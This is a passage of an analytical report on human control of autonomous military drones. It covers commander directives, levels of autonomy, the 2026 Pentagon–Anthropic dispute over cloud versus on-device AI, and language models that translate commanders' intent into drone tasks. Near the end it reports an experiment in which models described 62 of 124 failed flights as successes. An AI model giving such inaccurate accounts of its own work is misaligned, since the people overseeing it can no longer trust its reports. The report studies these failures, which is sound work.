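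The analogy is also weak, as Devitt recognises, because a patient signs for what happens to her own body, while a commander signs for what happens to other people. Devitt notes that the commander still risks legal liability and moral injury, the lasting psychological harm of having taken part in something wrong. But the lorry driver in the search area bears the physical risk and has signed nothing. A directive can establish who authorised an attack, but it cannot provide the driver's consent, and consent gives the medical version much of its moral force.

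#### Three problems of responsibility

Devitt wants the directive to cover three situations in which people struggle to stay responsible for machines. When many systems act at once, nobody can follow all their decisions, so planners should break down the group's behaviour beforehand and study many simulated runs. When a system acts very fast, as in cyber defence, planners should slow the simulation until a person can work through each decision. When a system acts very slowly, such as an underwater vehicle that spends weeks crossing an ocean, the people watching lose concentration, so planners should speed the simulation up.

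The twelve aircraft mainly raise the problem of numbers, and also of speed if they can fire within seconds. A rehearsal could run the same hour hundreds of times, with the jamming starting at different moments, and pause whenever an aircraft labels a vehicle. Devitt describes a prototype add-on for military simulation software that delays messages and corrupts sensor readings, though it needed more development before formal testing. Planners would also have to imagine the enemy's tricks. In one of her examples, recognition software reports 95% confidence that it has found an enemy truck when it has found only a set of cardboard wheels.

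#### Preparing the directive

For the planning process, Devitt takes eight functions of command from the historian Martin van Creveld and divides each into what people do beforehand and what the machine does afterwards. The table summarizes her scheme.

| Function | People, before the mission | The machine, out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Collect information | Compile what they know of both forces, weather and terrain | Senses the surroundings and detects differences from that baseline |
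| Store and display it | Build a digital copy of the battlefield | Processes data on board as the directive requires |
| Assess the situation | Work through scenarios at normal, fast and slow speeds | Compares sensor data with those scenarios |
| Analyse objectives and options | Compare ways of reaching the objective | Uses approved means that suit the updated situation |
| Decide | Set the options and the conditions that trigger them | Chooses within them, allowing for changes such as lost fuel |
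| Plan | Set the sequence of actions | Follows it |
| Issue orders | Send trial orders and check that the machine interprets them properly | Carries out the orders within the set limits |
| Monitor | Adjust the limits after simulated runs | Records its actions and reports when contact returns |

The assessment team would include the commander, lawyers, experienced operators and specialists in simulation, technology and decision-making. The resulting document would describe the machine and the conditions it can work in, the missions and limits its commander has authorised, and the legal rules that apply. It would set out the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility between the manufacturer and the people giving orders. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records machines must keep. For the search mission, the most important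 entry might be a delegated permission, which authorises named actions in advance for a stated area, time and target type.

The directive must also cover what the machine will leave undone. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret patrol should help a stranded boat even if that gives away its position. An officer on board could decide on the spot, but without one the commander must decide before departure, and she is as responsible for inaction as for action.

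Devitt expects the first directive for a weapon to take a lot of work and later ones to draw on a library of earlier documents and simulations. A library would help a staff with only a few hours to prepare, but they would also be tempted to copy last month's directive and sign it. Devitt warns about decisions that become box-ticking. Australia, which she uses as a case study, has not committed to the idea.

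### A scale of human involvement

A force can treat human involvement as a scale instead of choosing between control and command. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes five levels. As autonomy rises, people exercise judgment less at the moment of action and more in design and policy.

| Level | What the system does | The human's role | Main risk | What people must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
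| 1. Assistive | Finds patterns and makes recommendations | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and check the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts results | Decides, relying on AI | Too few options considered | Question the assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Watches and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Intervene at set points and review regularly |
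| 4. Conditional | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spread too thinly | Build in ethical limits and accountability |
| 5. High | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Oversees strategy from a distance | Unclear blame, escalation | Validate before use and set limits in doctrine |

Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply because autonomy increases. They would adjust the level of autonomy to the mission, with more human involvement when the risk is high and more autonomy when time is short. The principle is reasonable, but they offer no experiments to show when to move from one level to the next. They also don't explain what to do when a decision is both urgent and high-risk, such as whether to attack a launcher.

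Jamming complicates the scale further because it lets the enemy change the level. With a working link, aircraft that can attack unless an operator stops them are at about level 3. When the link is jammed, the same aircraft with the same software are at level 4, because the only human judgment left is what people put in beforehand. A commander should therefore approve the mission at the highest level it could reach during the hour, even if she expects it to be lower for most of that time.

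The 2025 essay proposes dividing oversight among three groups. System architects write the underlying logic, operational commanders set the mission's limits and ethical boundaries, and field supervisors stay in real-time contact so they can override or halt the machine. In the search mission, the two operators are the supervisors, and jamming cuts their contact with the machine. The architects and the commander then have to do in advance whatever they had expected the operators to do during the mission.

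Annett and Giordano want immediate human approval for choosing and attacking targets. They accept that this causes delay, but argue that the delay allows better discernment because only human reasoning can assess proportionality. That last claim is stronger than they need, since the commander's wider knowledge of the battle is reason enough to seek her approval. The argument for delay is convincing when a suspected launcher may be a lorry and can be found again later, but much less convincing when a launcher is about to fire at a city.

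### Which headquarters decides

*Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, Scherrenburg's paper for NATO's command and control centre, uses the standard division of military decisions into three levels. The strategic level deals with long-term aims and alliances, the operational level coordinates missions and resources, and the tactical level responds to events on the battlefield. Each level has a different part in deciding what the aircraft may do.

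Australia's official account, which Devitt summarises, shows how controls on autonomous weapons can be combined across stages. The government provides legal and strategic guidance and approves the decision to deploy a force. Military authorities test and certify the weapon, review its legality and choose the limits on its operation. The later decision to employ the weapon covers targeting permissions, rules of engagement and operating procedures. Each stage leaves records that auditors can examine.

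Under NATO's rule, commanders cannot delegate more authority than they received, so each level can narrow its permission but must ask a higher level to widen it. For example, a government might allow attacks on launchers without a live link. The operational headquarters could then confine them to the northern half of the area because a friendly convoy will be in the south. The mission commander could shorten the permitted period to twenty minutes after seeing the morning's traffic. An operator who thinks the boundary is unwise has to ask for a change while the link is still up.

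There are good reasons to divide the decision between levels of command, since a distant headquarters may know nothing about the traffic and a local commander may not know about the convoy. Devitt suggests that the officer who signs a directive needs intimate knowledge of the machine, while senior leaders need a summary of its main decision points. She proposes that, as a general rule, the higher commander should understand each directive and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment. That is sensible for a dozen aircraft, but a general responsible for thousands of machines would soon be approving directives based on summaries compiled from other summaries.

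Some permissions take effect through automatic checks. Scherrenburg describes a missile defence system that can fire within set limits once every component shows a green "go" signal. The method suits a narrow problem in which seconds count, but he warns about circumstances its designers did not foresee. A search aircraft might pass its checks on area, time window and target confidence and still mistake a lorry for its target. Whoever approves the permission has to judge how likely such a mistake is.

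American policy places responsibility in the chain of command but does not settle who in that chain should decide. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises the June presidential memorandum as requiring AI systems that people can steer and control, with clear accountability under the constitutional chain of command. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says this places accountability inside the military instead of with outside regulators.

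The think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* interprets the memorandum as placing accountability at every level of command. It also argues that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that directs weapons from elsewhere. That would close a loophole. If a program at headquarters chose the targets and sent aircraft to attack them, each aircraft might look like a simple munition carrying out instructions, even though no human had selected the targets.

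### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The United States is also creating a headquarters for this kind of warfare. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included a robot-warfare command under a four-star general in its defence bill (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*). On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It will have a four-star commander and "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of uncrewed systems (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The army, navy and other services will each set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

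An interim team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo, obtained by Vincent, that sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a nominee for commander and a date of 1 October 2027 for initial operations. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo states that if Congress does not provide it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reports that the start-up funds are also uncertain because they depend on a budget bill that may not pass.

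Critics expect the command to weaken oversight. Gabe Murphy of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense believes its purpose is to "cut out the oversight that autonomous systems so desperately need", and a former Pentagon official quoted in *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) predicts a financial "fiasco". Turse also reports that Hegseth suggested testing weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Hegseth wants engineers to learn quickly from combat, which can expose faults that a test range misses. But a weapon whose first serious test is a battle cannot meet the condition of tested predictability, and its commander would have little basis for signing a directive.

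Most of this criticism concerns buying and testing. The mission statement in the November memo also covers building and sustaining uncrewed forces, and it leaves open whether the new commander or the commander of a particular battle would approve attacks made without a communications link. The command could still improve those decisions. Hegseth plans new career paths for specialists in autonomous systems, and Devitt's directives would need officers who have the patience to work through hypothetical cases, understand probability and know the machines in detail.

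### A decision table for the search mission

A commander can start by asking whether the action is reversible and whether it could harm civilians. Time and link quality then determine whether the aircraft can consult a person. A wrong attack is no less harmful when a short deadline or a jammed link makes consultation harder. The entries below are one reasonable set of choices for the invented mission, not an official standard, and they assume that the aircraft are armed.

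| Decision | Reversible? | Civilians at risk | Time available | Good link | Jammed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share out the search area again after losing an aircraft | Yes | Very few | Minutes | Aircraft decide and report | Aircraft decide and keep a record |
| Follow a vehicle beyond the boundary | Partly, as the aircraft may reveal itself or enter another unit's airspace | Few | About a minute | Operator decides | Stay inside and store the sighting |
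| Attack in the northern half during the first twenty minutes | No | Some, in lorries on the roads | A minute or less | Operator approves | Hold, unless a delegated permission covers the attack |
| Attack anywhere else, or later | No | Many, near the villages | A minute or less | Operator approves after checking with the commander | Hold |

The hardest entry to decide is the attack in the north during jamming. Before permitting it, the commander would need a weapon that had passed the required senior review, test results showing how often its software mistakes lorries or decoys for launchers, and a reason why the target could not wait for the link to return. If any of these is missing, she should tell the aircraft to hold, even though a launcher may escape and fire later and she will have to answer for that too.

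## Choosing where the AI runs: data centre, device or both

When the link is jammed, the aircraft can carry out the commander's decisions for that situation only if they still have the software to do so, which depends on where the software runs. An AI model can run in a data centre, on the aircraft or partly on each. Its location also affects who can monitor, change and stop it. In 2026, where models run became an issue in a public dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic.

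### Three arrangements

A data centre has the power and cooling to run very large models. Every request goes through the same servers, so the people who run them can log and screen requests, replace the model for all users at once, or switch it off. But when jamming cuts the link, aircraft that rely on the data centre lose contact with both the model and their operators.

Running a model centrally does not guarantee that its maker can see how customers use it. The US military used a special version of Anthropic's model Claude through partner companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a safeguard recorded risk scores for users' prompts but could not intervene, and Anthropic could see neither the prompts nor the scores.

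A model on the device keeps working during the jamming. It has to fit the aircraft's memory and battery, so it is usually much smaller and does a narrower job. On-device models include the recognition, navigation and coordination software already described, and Monocle's *Balancing ethics and efficiency* also lists guidance that takes a drone to its target after communication fails. Each update has to reach every aircraft, and any aircraft that misses one flies with the old faults. The maker cannot monitor the model in use, and the force sees only the data that the aircraft transmits or brings back.

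A mixed arrangement moves functions between the data centre and the device as the link changes. While the link is good, the search aircraft could send pictures of a suspected launcher to a large model at headquarters, which would compare them with older satellite images and advise the operator. During jamming, the small recognition model on board would work alone. The mixed arrangement probably suits the mission best, but it relies on the weaker model when nobody can check that model's output. An intermittent link adds confusion, because advice from headquarters may arrive after the aircraft has moved on to a different vehicle. The designers therefore have to decide beforehand which model's answer takes precedence and how old an answer can be and still be used.

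### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two.

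In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services (Defense One, 2026). On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on the 26th. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain risk designation.

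Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, told Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found 25 pages of prohibitions in the existing contract, including one on planning strikes, and tested them with hypothetical cases. In one, hundreds of drones descend on a sleeping base, and only an automated laser can stop them. Michael said Anthropic agreed to an exception. In another, hypersonic missiles leave 90 seconds to respond. He said the company told him to call whenever he needed an exception. Anthropic called this account "patently false". People familiar with the company's view told Semafor that Anthropic had made an offer on missile defence (*Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*).

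Michael's better argument does not depend on which account is true. He said he could not foresee every exception that a department of three million people might need. He also feared that a supplier might withdraw its software during an operation. When an Anthropic executive asked the contractor Palantir about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, Michael took the question as a hint that Anthropic might do this. Anthropic denied it, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

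The argument has some force, because if a commander needed a supplier's approval in mid-battle, the supplier would hold part of her authority without any of her responsibility. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that the military cannot be sure what it can rely on if a supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

But a limit agreed in advance is different from a veto during battle. Anthropic said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, much as an engine maker might refuse to certify an engine above a certain altitude. According to an Atlantic report summarised by The Decoder, the company did not reject such weapons on principle and offered to help make them more reliable. "All lawful purposes" is also a loose standard for these weapons, because US law does not ban them and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite much of its own policy.

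### The cloud compromise

The Atlantic's *Inside Anthropic’s killer-robot dispute with the Pentagon* reports, from one source familiar with the negotiations, a suggestion to keep Claude in the cloud (remote data centres) and out of the weapons themselves. Claude might have compiled intelligence before an operation, but it would not have made the decision to kill. Anthropic rejected the idea because it saw the boundary between the cloud and the edge (the devices themselves) as a gradient. Drones can belong to networks that include data centres, and armed forces will want to keep them connected to the most capable models.

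In remarks quoted by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, the source also pointed out that the Pentagon's own cloud programme aims to bring computing power closer to the fighting. If a model on a server in Virginia makes battlefield decisions, the source argued, its distance from the battlefield makes little ethical difference. In The Atlantic's account, however, the talks finally ended over data about Americans, not weapons. The Pentagon had offered to remove qualifiers such as "as appropriate" from its pledges, but it still wanted to analyse that data in bulk.

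Within hours, OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment. OpenAI runs its own "safety stack", including classifiers that screen use of the models, and has security-cleared staff involved. It does not put its models on edge devices, so it argues that the deal cannot power fully autonomous weapons, "as this would require edge deployment".

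The published contract wording is weaker than that assurance. It allows use for all lawful purposes and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment but not manual control, so this clause may exclude very little. OpenAI says the contract refers to the policies as they stood when it was signed, which would protect against later changes. But the passage it published gives a date only for the directive, in a sentence about testing.

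Anthropic had a firm prohibition but no technical means to detect a breach, while OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept a way to check. OpenAI's arrangement also gives it more live influence over a military system than Anthropic had, because a classifier it runs could in principle block a request during an operation. The Pentagon accepted this arrangement from OpenAI while citing fear of interference as an objection to Anthropic.

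### What a cloud-only rule blocks

A cloud-only rule affects different steps of a strike in different ways. The table shows what a large model confined to a data centre could contribute to an armed version of the search mission, ignoring any contract terms.

| Contribution | Does the cloud-only rule block it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | No | The model studies old images and suggests where launchers may be hiding |
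| Target lists | No | It ranks suspected sites, and staff load the list before take-off |
| Tasking | No, but jamming does | It sends the nearest aircraft to a new sighting |
| Identifying a vehicle from live video | No, but jamming does | It labels the vehicle "launcher" and passes the label to the aircraft |
| Final target selection on the device | Yes | Other software on board has to choose, or the aircraft holds |

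OpenAI is right about the last row, because an aircraft cut off by jamming cannot use a model in a distant data centre. But the US definition of an autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator has to act after activation, not on where the computer is. With a good link, a server could choose a vehicle and send the aircraft to attack it without anyone approving the choice. The cloud-only rule would not prevent that, so the contract, the safety stack and the staff would have to do so.

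The earlier rows matter because the Pentagon wants AI in them. Its strategy calls for AI agents that help "from campaign planning through kill chain execution", according to DefenseMirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy*. The "kill chain" is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. A large model can also contribute to a strike without running on the weapon, because mistakes made early in the chain can persist after the link is lost. If the model wrongly lists a timber yard as a launcher site, the aircraft carries that error with it, and a simple recognition program may be more likely to identify a long lorry there as a launcher.

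The location still matters, though the source quoted by The Atlantic treated it as almost irrelevant. A model in a data centre leaves records that investigators can find even if the aircraft crashes, and people can shut it down while the attack is still being prepared. A cloud-only rule also keeps a general-purpose model from making the last decision unsupervised. But the rule binds only the supplier that agreed to it, and the armed force can buy the on-board software from another supplier.

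### The courts and the later agreements

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged both designations. Michael warned in a supporting memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to support this. Once a Claude model is in place, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change it, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before use. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation before her and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

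A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that the majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 procurement law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at subversion and deceit and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its restrictions.

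The rulings rest on different statutes and differ in focus. Lin concentrated on the model already delivered, while the appeals court gave more weight to the next one. Both concerns apply to the search aircraft. The supplier cannot switch off a model that technicians loaded before take-off, but the force may still need the supplier to provide its replacement. If the supplier trained the model to refuse certain tasks, the model may also refuse them during jamming.

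On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision upholding its designation gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse thought a rehearing was likely, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation remains in force.

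The Pentagon has found other suppliers. On 1 May it announced agreements covering classified networks with Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection, and added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The standard is "any lawful use", according to Curry's *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push* (2026).

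It is unclear how many of these companies negotiated limits like OpenAI's. The *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Warren's office says the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about contractual guardrails. Reflection would find a cloud-only promise especially hard to keep, because it makes what the German broadcaster DW calls open-source AI. Customers can usually copy such models onto their own hardware, including a drone's computer if the model is small enough.

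### Keeping the model replaceable

If a force worries about depending on a supplier, it can design its systems so that no single model is essential. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose that the state keep control of the rules, records and final approvals while commercial models supply only analysis. They identify five ways in which a supplier can gain influence over military decisions, even without meaning to:

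- It builds its own restrictions into the model or the terms of service.
- It updates the model, which changes the errors the model makes or the requests it refuses.
- It can withdraw access or raise the price.
- It knows things about the model's behaviour that the customer cannot inspect.
- Staff get used to the product and adapt their procedures to it.

The proposed remedy is to surround the model with layers that the state owns. One layer labels incoming data by source and reliability. The models then turn the data into summaries or options in a common format, so that staff can swap one model for another. State-run software chooses which model to use, applies the military's rules and sends doubtful cases to people. Authorised officials approve any consequential action, and a final layer keeps records and makes it possible to restore an earlier version. A buyer can test this arrangement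 by asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew.

Wei and Shu want the whole system to have four properties that preserve human authority. Contestability means that staff can reject a model's output without stopping the work. Traceability means that they can see which model, version, data and rules produced the output. Escalation means that ambiguous or high-stakes cases go to a higher level of review. Non-self-execution means that a model's output can never trigger an attack directly.

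With a good link, the search mission could have all four properties. An operator could reject the label "launcher", check which version of the software produced it and refer a doubtful case to the commander, and no aircraft would fire on the label alone. During jamming, the aircraft can still record how it reached the label, but nobody can contest it or receive the doubtful case. Non-self-execution then becomes the most important property. Under a strict reading, a disconnected aircraft must hold its fire. Under a looser reading, a delegated permission would count as the human approval, provided something other than the model checks whether the permission applies. Wei and Shu do not settle which reading is right for a machine out of contact.

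Their proposal is conceptual and untested by experiment, and they withhold its internal methods as trade secrets. Replacing a model is also difficult, even with a common format. Two recognition programs may both report 90% confidence but be wrong about different lorries, so a confidence threshold that suited the old program may be unsafe for the new one. According to Courtney in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, the Pentagon's January strategy includes a 30-day "AI Model Parity" requirement. Frequent replacement would leave little time to find such differences before the aircraft fly.

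State ownership of the rules would answer Michael's complaint, because no supplier could impose a limit through its model, but it would also remove a check that Anthropic thought necessary. A supplier could still warn that its model confuses lorries with launchers, but the force could ignore the warning. A commander who is to be responsible for the attack at least needs to see that warning before she signs the permission.

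## Writing the commander's intent so that a machine can follow it

A delegated permission sets out what the aircraft may do, but it usually leaves several actions to choose from while the link is down. The software can choose well only if someone has translated the commander's purpose into instructions. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, found that even human subordinates made decisions that matched their commander's intent in only 34% of situations. The officers who did match it tended to start by working out where friendly and enemy forces were, and they referred back to the written intent. Translating intent into software adds another step where its meaning can be lost.

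### From an order to instructions

Suppose that the twelve search aircraft are unarmed and that artillery will attack whatever they find. The commander writes three sentences:

> Find the mobile launchers so that our artillery can hit them before they move. Search the whole area within the hour, woods and farm buildings first, and report every launcher you find. At the end of the hour we should know where the launchers are and have all twelve aircraft on their way home.

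A lieutenant could start work with that, but for the aircraft the staff have to break it into six elements, each covering a different question. The table shows a plausible first draft.

| Element | Question for the staff | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What is the search for? | "Hit launchers before they move", stored as a note that has no effect on the software |
| Tasks | What must the aircraft do? | Fly over every sector, label vehicles, report launchers |
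| Hard constraints | What must hold however much the aircraft could gain by breaking it? | Stay inside the boundary, keep 200 metres apart, search the whole area by minute 60 |
| Preferences | Which of two permitted outcomes is better? | Searching woods and farm buildings early scores three times as much as searching open ground |
| Conditions for asking a human | When should an aircraft refer a decision to an operator? | Two aircraft give the same vehicle different labels |
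| End state | How will the software detect that the job is finished? | Every sector searched, every sighting sent, every aircraft heading home |

The software never breaks a hard constraint to gain a benefit, and a separate mechanism on the aircraft can enforce the constraint. The software uses preferences only to choose among the options that the constraints allow. Each condition for asking a human also needs a default answer that the software can use when jamming prevents a reply.

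Tasks are the easiest element to encode, which is why *Commander's Intent for Machines* (Corbett, 2025; reprinted in the Modern War Institute's *Autonomy Papers*, 2026) singles out the "key tasks" in US Army intent statements. In Corbett's fictional example, a unit launches small drones to look for enemy systems on a ranked list, and jamming soon cuts their link to the unit. The drones revert to the tasks the unit loaded beforehand. They visit the suspected locations in order and compare what their cameras detect with the list. A drone that finds a match estimates the target's coordinates, then flies back towards the place where it lost the link until it can send them. Corbett thinks the necessary technology exists, though not yet in a single military drone, and he notes that little research has tried to translate written military intent into machine tasks.

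A task given without its purpose can go badly wrong. Alex Miller, the US Army's technology chief, gave The Washington Times (2026) the example of breaching, or clearing a way through mines and other obstacles. "Any robot can do breaching if you run over a mine," he said, adding that this was not the intent.

### Representing the intent in software

The simplest representation is a play, a routine that engineers have programmed in advance, such as "search this rectangle in parallel lanes". The operator calls the play by name and fills in a few details, such as the corners of the rectangle. *Swarm Metaverse for Multi-Level Autonomy Using Digital Twins* lists this kind of behaviour selection as one established way to control a swarm, alongside parameter selection, in which the operator adjusts settings such as the spacing between drones. Testers can try each play thoroughly, and operators know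 what to expect from it. But a set of plays covers only the situations that its authors thought of. If it has no play for finding a launcher while the link is down, the aircraft will carry on with the current one.

A behaviour tree is more flexible. It arranges small actions and conditions in branches, which the software checks repeatedly. A "sequence" node runs its branches in order and stops if one fails, while a "fallback" node tries them in order until one succeeds. On a search aircraft, a fallback node might first try to send a sighting to the operators, then to pass it to another aircraft, and finally to store it. An officer can follow this order of priority on paper, but the tree does not contain the reason for it. Storing a sighting counts as success, so the software moves on even if the sighting will be worthless in ten minutes.

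Temporal logic can express the missing deadline. It is a mathematical notation for statements about what must happen always, eventually or before something else. One useful formula for the mission would be:

**G** (sighting → **F**≤5 reported)

The formula means that, at every moment of the mission, if an aircraft sights a launcher, headquarters has the report within five minutes. **G** stands for "globally", or always, and **F** for "finally", or at some point from now on. Without the "≤5", a report an hour later would satisfy the formula. Planning software can search for a plan that satisfies it, or show that none exists in the software's model of the mission. For example, the staff can learn before take-off that the nearest place with a working link is eight minutes away, too far to meet the deadline. But the formula is either true or false, so a report that arrives one second late counts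 the same as one that never arrives. A "sighting" also means only that the recognition software has labelled a vehicle as a launcher, and the vehicle may be a lorry.

Another approach is to restrict the language in which people give orders. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* recommends controlled languages, which have a finite set of sentence forms, because software can break such sentences into parts more easily. Restrictions may also help people, since teams that were free to adapt their wording seemed to perform better when the experimenters had told people to put everything about a waypoint into one message.

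*JSwarm* (Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, 2022) presents a restricted language for swarms, inspired by Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia that has only three main verbs: do, go and come. Simple swarms move by attraction and repulsion, so in JSwarm "come" means attraction to something, "go" means moving away from it, and "do" means staying put. In the demonstration, the sentence *Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1* expresses the intent that a robot sheepdog herd a particular flock. Longer sentences add a place and times. For example, *Dog1.Come((x = 40,y = 40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5* sends the dog to a point and gives it 20 seconds to collect a stray.

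Each JSwarm sentence corresponds directly to a rule in the swarm's equations of motion, which should prevent misunderstandings, but the published English translations are inconsistent. In one example, the number 30 means that a sheep must arrive within 30 seconds, while in another the same number in the same position means that a dog must start moving within 30 seconds. The three sentence forms also have no place for "because", "unless" or "never". Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet assumed complete and accurate information for this first version and left trials with people for later.

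The equations beneath JSwarm use weighted objectives, moving each simulated sheep according to a weighted sum of "desires", such as staying near the flock and avoiding the dog. In the search mission, software could add points for ground searched and subtract points for late reports, then choose the plan with the highest total. Weights suit trade-offs, which plays and logical formulas handle badly. They are a poor way to forbid anything, because a large enough reward will outweigh any finite penalty. They also mean little to a commander until someone explains what the aircraft would sacrifice because of each one.

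A practical system would combine several of these methods. A logical rule could set the boundary, a play could define the search pattern, and weights could determine the order of the woods. Someone then has to translate ordinary English into all three, and armed forces increasingly hope that a language model can do it.

### Language models as interpreters

Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025) reports a panel at which Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division said that AI would start to help his soldiers "when we can fly drones by command, not by pilot", and described drones that understand commander's intent as the threshold. On the same panel, Major General Clair Gill, the Army's top aviator, said that soldiers can already use large language models to tell a drone what to do, "but we basically program it", and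 the algorithms then carry out the instructions in a disciplined way.

The two generals were describing different abilities. Gill's drone converts a sentence into a program and runs it. To meet McIntosh's threshold, a drone would also have to act sensibly when the program no longer fitted the situation. The difference matters because McIntosh's division wants software that helps a $740 drone decide where to drop grenades. In its contest for voice-controlled swarms, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has set requirements that fall between the two. According to NextGen Defense, entries must interpret spoken or typed commands and operate within limits that the operator sets.

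Several recent experiments have tested the first ability, turning a sentence into drone tasks. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models control of ten simulated drones. A user described a mission in ordinary language, and the model, without human help, called functions such as "take off" or "go to this point" until it finished. Each model flew each mission ten times in calm, clear weather. The table gives the success rates of four of the models.

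| Model | Cover an area, with a ready-made planner | Cover an area, without it | Form a star | Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.7 | 100% | 70% | 50% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 60% | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20% | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The planner worked much like a play, dividing the rectangle into cells and assigning one to each drone. With it, GPT-5.2 often got the drones to the right places but then failed to land them and disarm the motors, so it completed the task but missed the end state. Its perfect score without the planner means less than it seems to, because a run in that version passed if just one drone took off and landed inside the rectangle and no drones collided. The separate coverage figure adds up the circles of ground that the cameras can see, even where they overlap, so ten drones above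 the same field would score as well as ten spread out at the same height.

The rule in the irrigation mission was to switch on the water if average humidity was below 57% or average temperature was above 30°C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. GPT-5.2 tended to irrigate when it should not have, and DeepSeek tended not to irrigate when it should have. A few lines of ordinary code would have applied the rule correctly every time. Newer models would probably do better, but a force gains nothing by leaving such a simple rule to a language model.

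*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports a larger test, with 1,010 simulated flights and results checked against flight records. Eleven core models received each mission as one plain-English paragraph. On one common autopilot, eight scored at least 90% on six routine missions, which included flying a square and returning to the launch point. Only one model reached 90% when the scoring also included whether the drone hovered for the requested ten seconds in the first mission. Of 110 attempts at the hover, 26 came within two seconds of the requested time and 53 ended before eight seconds. The models mistimed the hover because a language model has no clock, and time passes for it only between function calls.

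The models' own accounts were also unreliable. Of 124 failed flights, including a few on real aircraft, the models reported 62 as successes. In 23 of those cases, the control software had returned a message that was true but easy to misread. Most often the message was "success", which meant that the aircraft had accepted a command to move, although it had not yet moved.

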